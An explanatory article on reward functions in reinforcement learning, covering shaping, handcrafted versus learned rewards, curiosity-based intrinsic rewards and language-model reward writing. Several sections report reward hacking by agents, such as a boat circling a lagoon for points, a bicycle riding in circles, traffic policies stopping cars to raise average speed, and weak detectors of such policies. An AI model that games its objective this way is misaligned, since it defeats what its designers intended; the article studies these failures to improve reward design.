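# Learned and handcrafted reward functions: general pretraining rewards versus task-specific reward design

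## What is a reward function, and in what ways can rewards differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as possible. The reward is a number that a rule, called the reward function, computes from what the program does or from the situation that results. Researchers have used this method to build the Go program AlphaGo, to teach robots to handle objects and to turn language models into assistants. Rewards differ in their source and purpose. An engineer can write a formula for one goal, or a model fitted to data can supply the number. Some rewards aren't tied to a particular goal and serve only to make a program explore and pick up abilities before anyone has set it a task.

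### States, actions and returns

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) instructed simulated and real robot arms to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They counted an attempt as a success if that drawer ended at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer was already partly open at the start.

The program that controls the arm is the agent, and its environment is the arm, the cabinet and the physics that governs them. The state is the situation at a given moment. In a simulator the state is a list of exact positions, while a real robot has only camera images and its own joint readings. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action, such as a short movement of the gripper, based on the state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, the reward function gives a number for the step, and the cycle repeats. One attempt at the drawer is called an episode and lasts 75 steps.

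Training aims at a large total over time, the return, and will accept a poor reward now for a better one later. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, defines the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less, so speed pays. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the outset, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and an agent in front of a closed drawer may gain nothing by reaching for the handle. Luo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, at which a reward for the last of the 75 decisions keeps about 93% of its worth at the first.

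If an agent is rewarded only when a drawer is open, reaching for the handle earns nothing, even though it is a good move. The value function accounts for this by giving, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there on. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as a measure of immediate performance and value as a measure of long-run performance. An example from Murphy shows how value spreads backwards from a goal. An agent moves up or down a column of five squares and earns 1 for reaching the bottom one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step down is worth 1 from the square next to the goal, 0.9 from the square above that, and 0.81 from the one above that. Agents have to learn such values from experience. The network that estimates them is called the critic, and the policy, which is improved using those estimates, is called the actor.

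Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the state that will follow an action. An agent can use the model to predict the results of its movements before making them, so it needs fewer real attempts. Murphy notes that methods without a model may need a great many real attempts to find a good policy.

States, actions and the way one state leads to another are part of the environment. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a task designer has to craft the reward function, often from only a verbal description of the goal. This approach relies on the reward hypothesis, a conjecture that any goal or purpose can be expressed as a single number to accumulate. Murphy thinks whether it holds depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Some rewards also have to take in a stretch of the episode, not just its latest state, because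 a snapshot of an open drawer, for example, does not show whether the robot opened it or found it that way.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The plainest reward for the drawer is a check at the end of the episode:

`reward = 1 if opening_mm >= 54 else 0`

This reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step, and an agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that use language models to write rewards, notes that such completion flags can match the designer's intention well and still be too sparse for efficient learning. How much this hinders learning depends on the starting policy. A policy that moves the arm at random might never receive a 1. One of the policies Luo and colleagues started with had already had supervised training and opened the drawer in 17.2% of attempts, so the check above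 would return a 1 about one time in six.

A dense reward arrives at most steps along the way. Luo and colleagues also used a reward that pays for each increase in the completed fraction of the 54 mm:

`reward = min(opening_now / 54, 1) - min(opening_before / 54, 1)`

Pulling the drawer from 10 mm to 20 mm gives a reward of about 0.19, and pushing it back to 10 mm gives about −0.19. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the final fraction minus the initial one, so this reward function spreads out a total that a single reward at the end could have given. The reward is still zero while the gripper is moving to the handle. An engineer can add terms that reward this movement, a practice known as reward shaping, though added terms may also bias the goal.

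According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), many recent robotics projects manage with sparse rewards alone, while others design denser rewards by hand or learn them from videos and demonstrations. A reward's density therefore doesn't determine how it is produced.

### Source and scope

Rewards also differ in source and scope. A person writes a handcrafted reward as a formula or program, whereas a learned reward comes from a model fitted to data such as videos, demonstrations, human preferences or the agent's own experience. A task-specific reward measures success or progress on one stated goal, while a general reward serves many tasks or prepares an agent for tasks not yet specified. All four combinations of source and scope exist, although handcrafted rewards are usually task-specific and many learned ones are general. Each combination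 gives a different reward for the robot at the cabinet.

| | One task | Many tasks, or none yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Handcrafted** | `5 * (near(handle, target) + near(hand, handle))` | `1 / sqrt(visits[state])` |
| **Learned** | `drawer_classifier(camera_features)` | `prediction_error(state, action, next_state)` or `video_model(frames, "open the middle drawer")` |

The handcrafted drawer formula simplifies one from *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. The original is five times the sum of two terms, each with a maximum of 1, so the highest possible reward is 10. One term reaches its maximum when the handle is within 2 cm of its target position, and the other when the hand is within 1 cm of the handle, with horizontal errors counting three times as much as vertical ones. Outside those margins each term declines smoothly, so moving the gripper toward the handle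 increases the reward even before the drawer moves. Every constant is hand-picked for this one task, and the benchmark's reward for closing a drawer has a different structure.

A learned reward can be just as narrow. Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier for the drawer on 384 recorded attempts, 91 of them successful. It takes a summary of the camera images, covering how the scene looks near the end of the attempt and how that differs from the beginning, and outputs a probability of success. The training labels came from the simulator's exact measurements, but the classifier does not receive those measurements when it scores an attempt. This matters on a real cabinet, where a formula that uses the opening in millimetres requires a way to measure it. For a second task, stacking a red cube on a block, the researchers had to train another classifier on different labels.

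A person can also write a reward by hand with no task in mind. For example, the designer can divide the possible positions of the gripper and the drawers into cells, count the visits to each cell, and give a reward of one over the square root of the count, which is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists a reward of this form among those that push an agent to cover as many states as it can. It encourages the agent to pull at drawers, because a newly open drawer is a new state, but it rewards opening the upper drawer exactly as much as opening the middle one. Researchers call such a reward an exploration bonus when they add it to a task reward during training.

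Prediction error is a learned reward. The agent's world model predicts the next state, or an encoding of the next camera image, and the reward is the size of the model's error. When the agent first pulls a drawer open, the prediction is wrong and the reward is high. Once the model has learned how drawers move, the same pull produces little reward. This reward is self-supervised because it needs no human labels of success.

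Reward models trained on video are general in another way. Robometer, which Luo and colleagues used on the drawer, takes eight frames of an attempt and the written instruction, and returns a probability of success. Because the task is an input, the same network can score cube stacking when given a different instruction, and nobody has to build a new reward.

The surveys classify rewards in slightly different ways. Xie and colleagues divide them by scope, separating extrinsic rewards, which specify a task, from intrinsic rewards, which encourage an agent to gather varied experience or develop useful skills. Yu and colleagues use the same distinction but also divide rewards by source, which is either a human or an AI model. They list prediction error under "human", presumably because a person devised the rule. If the test is whether a model fitted to data computes the number, prediction error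 is a learned reward. Some rewards are hard to classify under any scheme. Visit counts work only where states repeat, which camera images hardly ever do, so researchers replace the count with an estimate of how common a state is, and that estimate may itself come from a learned model. A language model can also write the code for a task reward, but the result is still a formula that an engineer can read and edit.

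Rewards in language-model training also differ in where the criterion comes from and how far it can be reused. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) uses these two differences to distinguish a programmed check, which compares an answer with the reference answer for that particular question, from a learned reward model, which extends human judgments to answers that no human has seen.

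### Pretraining and fine-tuning

General rewards are most useful when training has more than one phase. Pretraining is the broad first phase, before the final task is known, and fine-tuning is the later phase, in which the agent adapts to that task. Xie and colleagues say pretraining should give the agent good representations, which encode what it perceives in ways that make later learning easier, and skills it can combine into more complex behaviour. In the cabinet example, an agent might first spend a long time moving the gripper and drawers for a novelty reward. Someone then asks for the middle drawer, and training continues from the same networks with the 54 mm check as the reward.

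Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, used different rewards for pretraining and fine-tuning. They had ChatGPT write a wide variety of instructions and drew one for each pretraining episode. R3M, a model trained on first-person videos of people handling things, then scored how well the agent's camera images fitted the instruction. The pretraining reward gave this score a weight of 0.1 and a novelty measure a weight of 0.9. For fine-tuning, they switched to a handcrafted dense reward computed from the simulator's exact state. They did this because the R3M score fluctuated a good deal even over expert demonstrations, which made it a doubtful target for a finished policy but possibly a useful guide for exploration. Other researchers had used scores of this type as task rewards, so a reward's scope depends partly on how people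 use it, not only on how they made it.

### What a change of task costs

If the owner of the cabinet now wants the bottom drawer open, an engineer has to put a new handle and a new target position into the handcrafted formula. Putting a cup in the drawer would require new terms for grasping and carrying. The first Meta-World rewards were made this way. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports that the benchmark's developers wrote a reward for picking up and placing an object, then cut or altered parts of it for each further task, and that a second set on a different scale later replaced all of these rewards. For the bottom drawer, the success classifier needs new labelled attempts, while Robometer needs a new sentence. The visit count and the prediction error need no change because neither referred to the middle drawer.

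For the same reason, an agent can collect a high novelty reward for hours without opening the middle drawer. A task-specific reward defines the goal, but people have to design a new reward for every goal. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this effort as growing with each task that a general robot policy adds. A reusable reward spares people that work, but the goal then has to come from an instruction that accompanies the video or from a later phase of training with its own reward.

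## How is a reward written for one task, and what goes wrong?

A reward for one task usually starts as a test of success, such as checking that a drawer is open at least 54 mm. Because that reward is sparse, the designer adds weighted terms for distance, effort and contact. An agent can then earn reward from any of these terms without finishing the task. Theorists have worked out which added terms leave the best policy unchanged, and several studies have examined how people choose the others. More recently, researchers have had language models write the reward code.

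### From a success test to a weighted sum

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles while following commands for speed and direction. They counted an attempt as a success if the robot got across without its body touching anything. That test gives no guidance on how to take a first step, so they used a weighted sum of nine terms as the training reward.

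| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | match between commanded and actual horizontal velocity | 1 |
| Turning | match between commanded and actual turning rate | 0.5 |
| Bobbing | squared vertical velocity of the body | −4 |
| Tilting | squared roll and pitch rates | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | squared joint velocities and accelerations | −0.001 |
| Torque | squared joint torques | −0.00002 |
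| Abrupt commands | squared rate of change of the joint targets | −0.25 |
| Collisions | contacts at the knees or shanks, or of a foot with a vertical surface | −0.001 |
| Foot air time | seconds that each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 | 2 |

The program multiplies each weight by the length of a time step, so the weights are in units of reward per second. The two matching terms have the form $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.25)$, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls smoothly as the error grows. A speed error of 0.5 metres per second gives 0.37, and an error of 1 metre per second gives 0.02. A robot that walks too slowly therefore earns more from the speed term than one that stands still.

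The weights look very uneven because the terms have different units. Even with a torque weight of 0.00002, twelve joints that each exert 20 newton metres reduce the reward by about 0.1 per second, a tenth of the most that the speed term can give. Bobbing at 0.1 metres per second subtracts 0.04 per second, while bobbing at 0.5 metres per second subtracts 1, which cancels the speed term's maximum. A robot commanded to walk at 0.75 metres per second gets about 0.1 per second from the speed term even if it stands still. If the penalties took 0.9 per second more from a walking robot than from a motionless one, walking would earn no more reward than standing still.

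The robot always settled on a trot, but with the first reward weights it often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low. The researchers adjusted the weights until these faults disappeared. A training run took under 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so they could test each new set of weights quickly. The tuned reward also worked unchanged on an older ANYmal and on one with an arm on its back. For the Unitree A1, which is a quarter as heavy, they reduced the torque penalty, and the two-legged Cassie needed an extra reward term for standing on one foot before it would walk. The final policy climbed stairs with steps of up to 20 cm almost every time in simulation.

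Only some of the nine terms describe the goal. The researchers wanted the robot to match the commanded speed, and low torque is arguably part of the goal too, but they added the foot term to get longer steps, which look better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, sum up the advice of two standard textbooks as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Designers who ignore that advice usually want to speed up learning, but the agent may then put their hints about how to reach the goal ahead of the goal itself.

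### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this risk. The designer picks a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state that expresses roughly how promising it is. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent then receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

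where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Suppose a robot starts 3 metres from a goal and moves 1 metre per step. The designer gives it a reward of 1 for each step closer to the goal and nothing for a step away. If the robot steps forward and back again, it earns 1 and ends up where it began. In a 200-step episode it can do this 100 times and earn 100, whereas walking straight to the goal earns 3 plus the reward for reaching it. Pacing back and forth therefore earns more unless the reward for reaching the goal is at least 97.

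Now let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. With $\gamma = 1$, the step from 3 metres to 2 adds $-2 - (-3) = 1$, and the step back adds $-3 - (-2) = -1$. The loop adds up to zero, as does every other loop, however long. In general the added terms cancel in pairs, and over $n$ steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

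With $\gamma = 0.99$, the pacing robot gains about 0.06 from the shaping terms on its first loop. But its total from these terms only rises towards 3, and a robot that walks straight to the goal, where the potential is 0, gets exactly 3 from them. In the long run, shaping adds the negative of the starting state's potential to the return of every policy, so the original reward alone determines which policy is best.

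*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, derives the result for single actions. The Q-value of an action is the expected return after taking it in a given state. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. This identity holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than this kind of shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive constant may make a worse policy optimal.

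In Klassen's version without discounting, the guarantee assumes that the final state has a potential of zero, which cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. Suppose that a designer adds the completed fraction of the drawer's 54 mm as a potential but omits this correction when the episode ends. One policy always pulls the drawer to 40 mm and leaves it there. Another opens it fully in one attempt out of five and otherwise leaves it shut. On the success check alone, they average 0 and 0.2. With the uncorrected progress term, they average 0.74 and 0.4, so the policy that never succeeds scores higher. Subtracting the final potential restores the averages to 0 and 0.2.

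The theorem does not specify which potential helps. Klassen points out that the optimal value function is ideal because it would make learning easy, though anyone who had it would not need to train. A designer can try to approximate it. In one of the original experiments, an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner, receives a reward of −1 per step, and moves as intended with a probability of 0.8. It gets roughly 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step, so Ng and colleagues set the potential to the negative of the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. At 18 squares from the goal, this potential is −22.5.

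A poor guess slows training but doesn't change the goal. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms this kind of shaping amounts to starting the learner with different Q-values, which later experience overwrites. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that how much shaping helps depends on the initial Q-values and the environment's rewards, and that shifting the whole potential by a constant can make it more effective. The shift preserves the differences in potential between states, but it changes the added term by $(\gamma - 1)$ times the constant. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a shift of 10 lowers the reward at each step by 0.1, which can affect where an inexperienced agent explores.

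### The bicycle and the boat

Agents have exploited this kind of loop in experiments. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, which Klassen quotes, the agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the roughly half of each circle where it approached the goal, and was not penalised on the rest. With a potential that depended on the distance to the goal, the penalty for driving away would have cancelled the reward for approaching.

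Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a different case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its scores averaged 20% above human players'.

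In the experiment, the score was the whole reward. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not based on a potential. This is right if one imagines that somebody added the points to a reward for finishing. But the theorem applies to shaping rewards added to an original reward, and here nobody had written the original. Someone would first have had to turn "finish the race" into a number. A potential based on progress around the course could then have guided the agent without changing the best policy.

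### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues reviewed the handwritten rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that at least 13 rewarded the results of good driving and also some habit of it, such as keeping near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. A good driver would sometimes break each of these habits. For instance, a penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving away from a vehicle that is behaving unpredictably.

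They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the authors, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none of those eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the additions were safe.

The reviewers then compared two trips under each reward. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

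It is easy to accidentally write a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 for progress and a crash subtracts 30. Crashing halfway then earns 50 − 30 = 20, while staying parked earns 0. A penalty of 150 corrects the order, since the crash now earns −100, but it is still far too small. A policy that completes half its trips and crashes halfway through the rest averages 0, the same as staying parked, even though it crashes once every 15 kilometres. For the break-even point to be one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be 1,000,000.

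Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards. Even under the two that scored parking above crashing, driving broke even with parking at a crash rate higher than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Under the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would still score higher than leaving the car parked. One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which road-safety standards don't apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so they show flaws in the tasks as written but don't predict what each trained car would do.

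Knox and colleagues accept that a harsh crash penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move, which is an argument for a mild one. They suggest instead starting with a better policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Raising the penalty lets the agent finish training on the reward the designer intended, whereas a permanently mild penalty leaves the wrong goal in place after the agent has learned to drive.

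### How experts arrive at their rewards

All eight author teams who told Knox and colleagues about their design process had written the reward as a weighted sum, then changed its weights or terms until they were satisfied with the trained policy. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 expert practitioners about their latest reward function, and 92% had also used trial and error. To study the consequences, they needed a task with an undisputed measure of success.

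One example is a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it is hungry unless it has just eaten. The true measure of performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

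The first experiment covered 5,196 of these reward functions. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each, ranked the functions by the true measure, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. Agreement between the rankings before and after a change of discount factor or learning rate was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across four learning algorithms tested on 107 functions written by experts, agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Under one of these functions, agents trained with the algorithm DDQN stayed fed for an average of about 232,000 steps out of a million, while those trained with A2C stayed fed for 107 steps. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the true measure without any hints.

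A reward may therefore work well because of the algorithm its designer happened to use. This is a problem for research that compares algorithms, because the designer usually tuned the reward on one of them.

In the second experiment, 30 participants from four universities, most of them graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same world. Of these participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy fails the true task in at least one layout of food and water. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. Participants who checked their reward only on an easy layout could have missed the fault.

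The most common cause was choosing the four numbers by asking how good each state was, which 83% of the participants did. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry and −1 for being both. This ranking seems sensible, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step, or 60 over the episode, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. The best policy under this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. The bicycle rode in circles for the same reason. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

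Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their reward, meaning that an earlier reward they tried did clearly better than their final choice on at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, because it can include a participant who picked the best reward for their own algorithm. The finding of invalid rewards is stronger because it doesn't depend on any learning algorithm, though it comes from a single toy world and a one-hour session. Participants also made the task harder than it was by adding hints, which 97% of them did even though all the available algorithms could learn from the plain measure of success.

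### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

A flawed reward can go unnoticed while the agent is too weak to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulations, covering road traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and paired each with a true reward used only for measurement. Some of the flawed rewards gave one consideration too little weight, some replaced the right quantity with a related one, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the road network. They then trained policies whose neural networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

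As the networks grew, agents tended to earn more of the flawed reward. For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly at some network size. The clearest example is a motorway with a slip road, where the policy controls some of the cars and simple models of human drivers control the rest. The true goal was to keep the average journey short, and the flawed reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance to the traffic, but larger ones stopped their own cars on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the cars stopped on the slip road never finished their journeys.

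Longer training and finer control over actions can also make an agent more capable, as larger networks do. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the flawed reward about the same and reduced the true one. Checking how well the two rewards agree would not have given much warning, because they were strongly correlated in most of the cases the researchers examined, even in the behaviour of the fully trained policies.

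Two of the five failures depend on what one counts as the true goal. In the diabetes simulation, the flawed reward measured only the patient's health risk, and larger networks lowered that risk by using more insulin. Pan and colleagues call this a failure because they took the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, but a patient with good insurance might well choose the larger network. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and restrictions low on average. This counts as worse only because the true reward includes the political damage from acting before the public sees a reason. The traffic cases don't have this ambiguity. Some flawed rewards did no harm. Agents rewarded for surviving in Riverraid while shooting as little as possible got better at the real game as their networks grew, although a few exploited a bug that kept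 their plane motionless at the start.

These results matter for designers who tune rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train for longer on their final reward than on the versions they tried while tuning. If so, the final agent is stronger than the ones the designer used to check the reward, and a sudden drop may occur somewhere between them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far their actions departed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector they report did little better than chance on at least one of five test problems.

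### Language models as reward writers

Trial and error is slow work for people, and much of it consists of writing short programs and reading training curves. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this work to a language model. Their system takes a description of the task in words, the source code of the environment, and a fitness function, which scores how well a trained policy does the task. It then repeats a loop:

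1. The language model writes a batch of different reward functions as code.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the fitness function scores the results.
3. The system adds the best program, its score and feedback on its training to the prompt.
4. The language model writes a new batch in the light of that feedback, and the system keeps the best program found in any round.

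Generating reward programs in batches helps because a first attempt may not run, or may run but teach the wrong thing. If each program had an independent 50% chance of failing, all eight programs in a batch would fail less than 1% of the time. The method needs no reward template or environment-specific prompt, so the same system can be used on different robots. Its developers describe the result as human-level reward design.

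The loop is still trial and error, but faster. It selects the reward that works best with one algorithm, one set of settings and one length of training. The rewards in Booth and colleagues' experiments were selected the same way, so they fit one algorithm and failed with others. Booth and colleagues warn about automated methods that choose a reward first and tune everything else afterwards, and suggest searching for the reward and the other choices together.

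Later systems differ mainly in what they feed back to the language model. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. Text2Reward, from the same period as Eureka, turns an instruction and a description of the environment into reward code. R*, from 2025, evolves rewards from modules and fits their numerical parameters to preferences between recorded attempts, so the language model no longer has to choose the weights.

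A robot told to trot may pull itself along on its front legs and drag the hind ones, yet still earn a high reward for forward speed. Because this fault may not show in the training statistics, ROOT has another model watch videos of each trained policy and describe what is wrong. It stores every reward program with its policy, training statistics and critique in a tree, where each branch is a revision of an earlier program. Before each new attempt, one language model proposes a change, a second looks for objections in the record of past attempts, and a third decides which program to revise and how. If a revision makes things worse, the search can return to an earlier version.

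Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other systems on seven simulated tasks, using the same language model throughout. For the five tasks that required a particular gait, they scored each policy from the simulator's data. Every score depends on whether the correct feet touched the ground together or in the correct order. The trot and pace scores also depend on how smoothly the robot moved and how well it kept to the commanded speed.

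| Gait | Eureka | Text2Reward | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 79.6% | 78.1% | 86.8% |
| Pace | 74.9% | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| Canter | 0.8% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Sideways crab-crawl | 1.8% | 65.2% | 47.7% |
| Spider-like creep | 1.0% | 15.9% | 35.5% |

On the last three gaits, ROOT's average fell from 51% to 11% without the record of past attempts, and to 2% without either the record or the video critique. The margins between systems are uncertain because the researchers tested each selected policy on three random seeds but did not repeat the searches. The language model could write different programs on a second run, which could change the ranking.

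They also ran ROOT's trotting policy, trained on an automatically written reward, on a real Unitree Go2 robot and compared it with the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-engineered reward. Over seven or eight trials each, ROOT's policy had the most regular stepping rhythm and the steadiest coordination between diagonal legs. They did not test which controller handles rough ground or a heavy load best.

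These systems automate the choice of terms, the weights and the rounds of revision, but they don't decide what counts as success. In Eureka a person supplies the fitness function, and a bad one would misdirect the whole search. If the game score in CoastRunners were the fitness function, Eureka would search for the reward that best teaches a boat to circle the lagoon. Some tasks already have a suitable measure, such as a program that checks a language model's answer to a sum, but a gait does not. ROOT replaces the fitness function during its search with a video model's judgement, which raises the question of how far a learned judge can be trusted under optimisation pressure. The ROOT researchers scored one competing system at 0% on the trot using the simulator's data, but three video models gave it an average of 3.9 out of 5.

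Human-written metrics can also be incomplete. On the crab-crawl task, Text2Reward's policy scored higher than ROOT's on foot contacts, 65% to 48%. But human judges who watched pairs of videos preferred ROOT's crawl to those of the other systems taken together. The researchers concluded that foot contacts do not fully capture what people mean by moving like a crab.

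## What does an agent maximise when no task has been given?

An agent that trains before anyone has chosen a task still needs a number to maximise, and self-supervised rewards supply one. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for such rewards, sorts them into three families. Knowledge-based rewards are high where the agent's predictions are wrong or uncertain. Data-based rewards are high in states far from those the agent has already visited. Competence-based rewards are high when the agent's choices have recognisable consequences.

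A robot at the cabinet might pull a drawer under any of the three families of reward, because it may not yet predict what the pull will do, because an open drawer may look unlike anything it has recorded, or because different choices may leave different drawers open. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 rewards from these families in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* and noted that some methods mix them.

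### Prediction error

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two versions of the knowledge-based reward in separate 1991 papers. One rewards an agent for the error of its predictions, and the other for the improvement in those predictions as it learns. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that measuring improvement takes a lot of computation, which helps explain why many later methods use the error.

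Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, added a prediction-error bonus to the score in 14 Atari games. When their model predicted raw video frames, the bonus was nearly equal at most time steps, so it did not guide the agent. They therefore compressed each frame into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and had the model predict those. In the bowling game, an agent without the bonus settled on knocking down the same six pins. With the bonus, the model soon learned to predict that result, and the agent tried other release points.

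Compressed frames can still contain a lot that doesn't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will go, so an agent that is curious about pixels will watch the leaves for ever. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, learns features that leave such things out:

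1. An encoder $\phi$ turns the images before and after an action into feature vectors, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
2. An inverse model guesses from these two vectors which action the agent took. Training on this guess shapes the encoder.
3. A forward model predicts the second vector from the first vector and the action.
4. The forward model's error becomes the reward.

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\bigr\|^2$$

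Here $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction and $\eta$ sets the scale.

The movement of leaves does not help the inverse model predict the agent's action, so the encoder can leave it out. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover whatever the agent controls and whatever affects the agent, such as a car driven by someone else. The inverse model is better suited to capturing what the agent controls. If the car's movement does not help predict the agent's last action, the encoder may leave out the car as well.

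### The noisy screen

A television that shows white noise is a harsher test than the leaves. Take a single pixel that is 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. If a model predicts the value $c$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12 c^2 + \tfrac12 (1-c)^2 = 0.25 + (c - 0.5)^2$$

An agent that maximises raw prediction error does best by staying in front of a screen of random noise. If each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however long the model trains. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) used input images of 42 by 42 pixels. If all 1,764 pixels were random, the summed error would average at least 441 per step, while a drawer whose movement the model had learned to predict would produce almost none.

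ICM can ignore a screen that flickers by itself, but not one that switches to a random picture when the agent presses a button. The changed picture shows that the agent pressed the button, so the inverse model can use it and the encoder has to keep some information about it. The forward model still can't predict which picture will appear. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, acknowledge that ICM's features fail when the agent is the source of the noise.

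They proposed training several forward models instead of one and using their disagreement as the reward. They used five networks with different starting weights and trained each on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of the predictions:

$$r_t = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl\| f_i(x_t, a_t) - \bar f(x_t, a_t) \bigr\|^2$$

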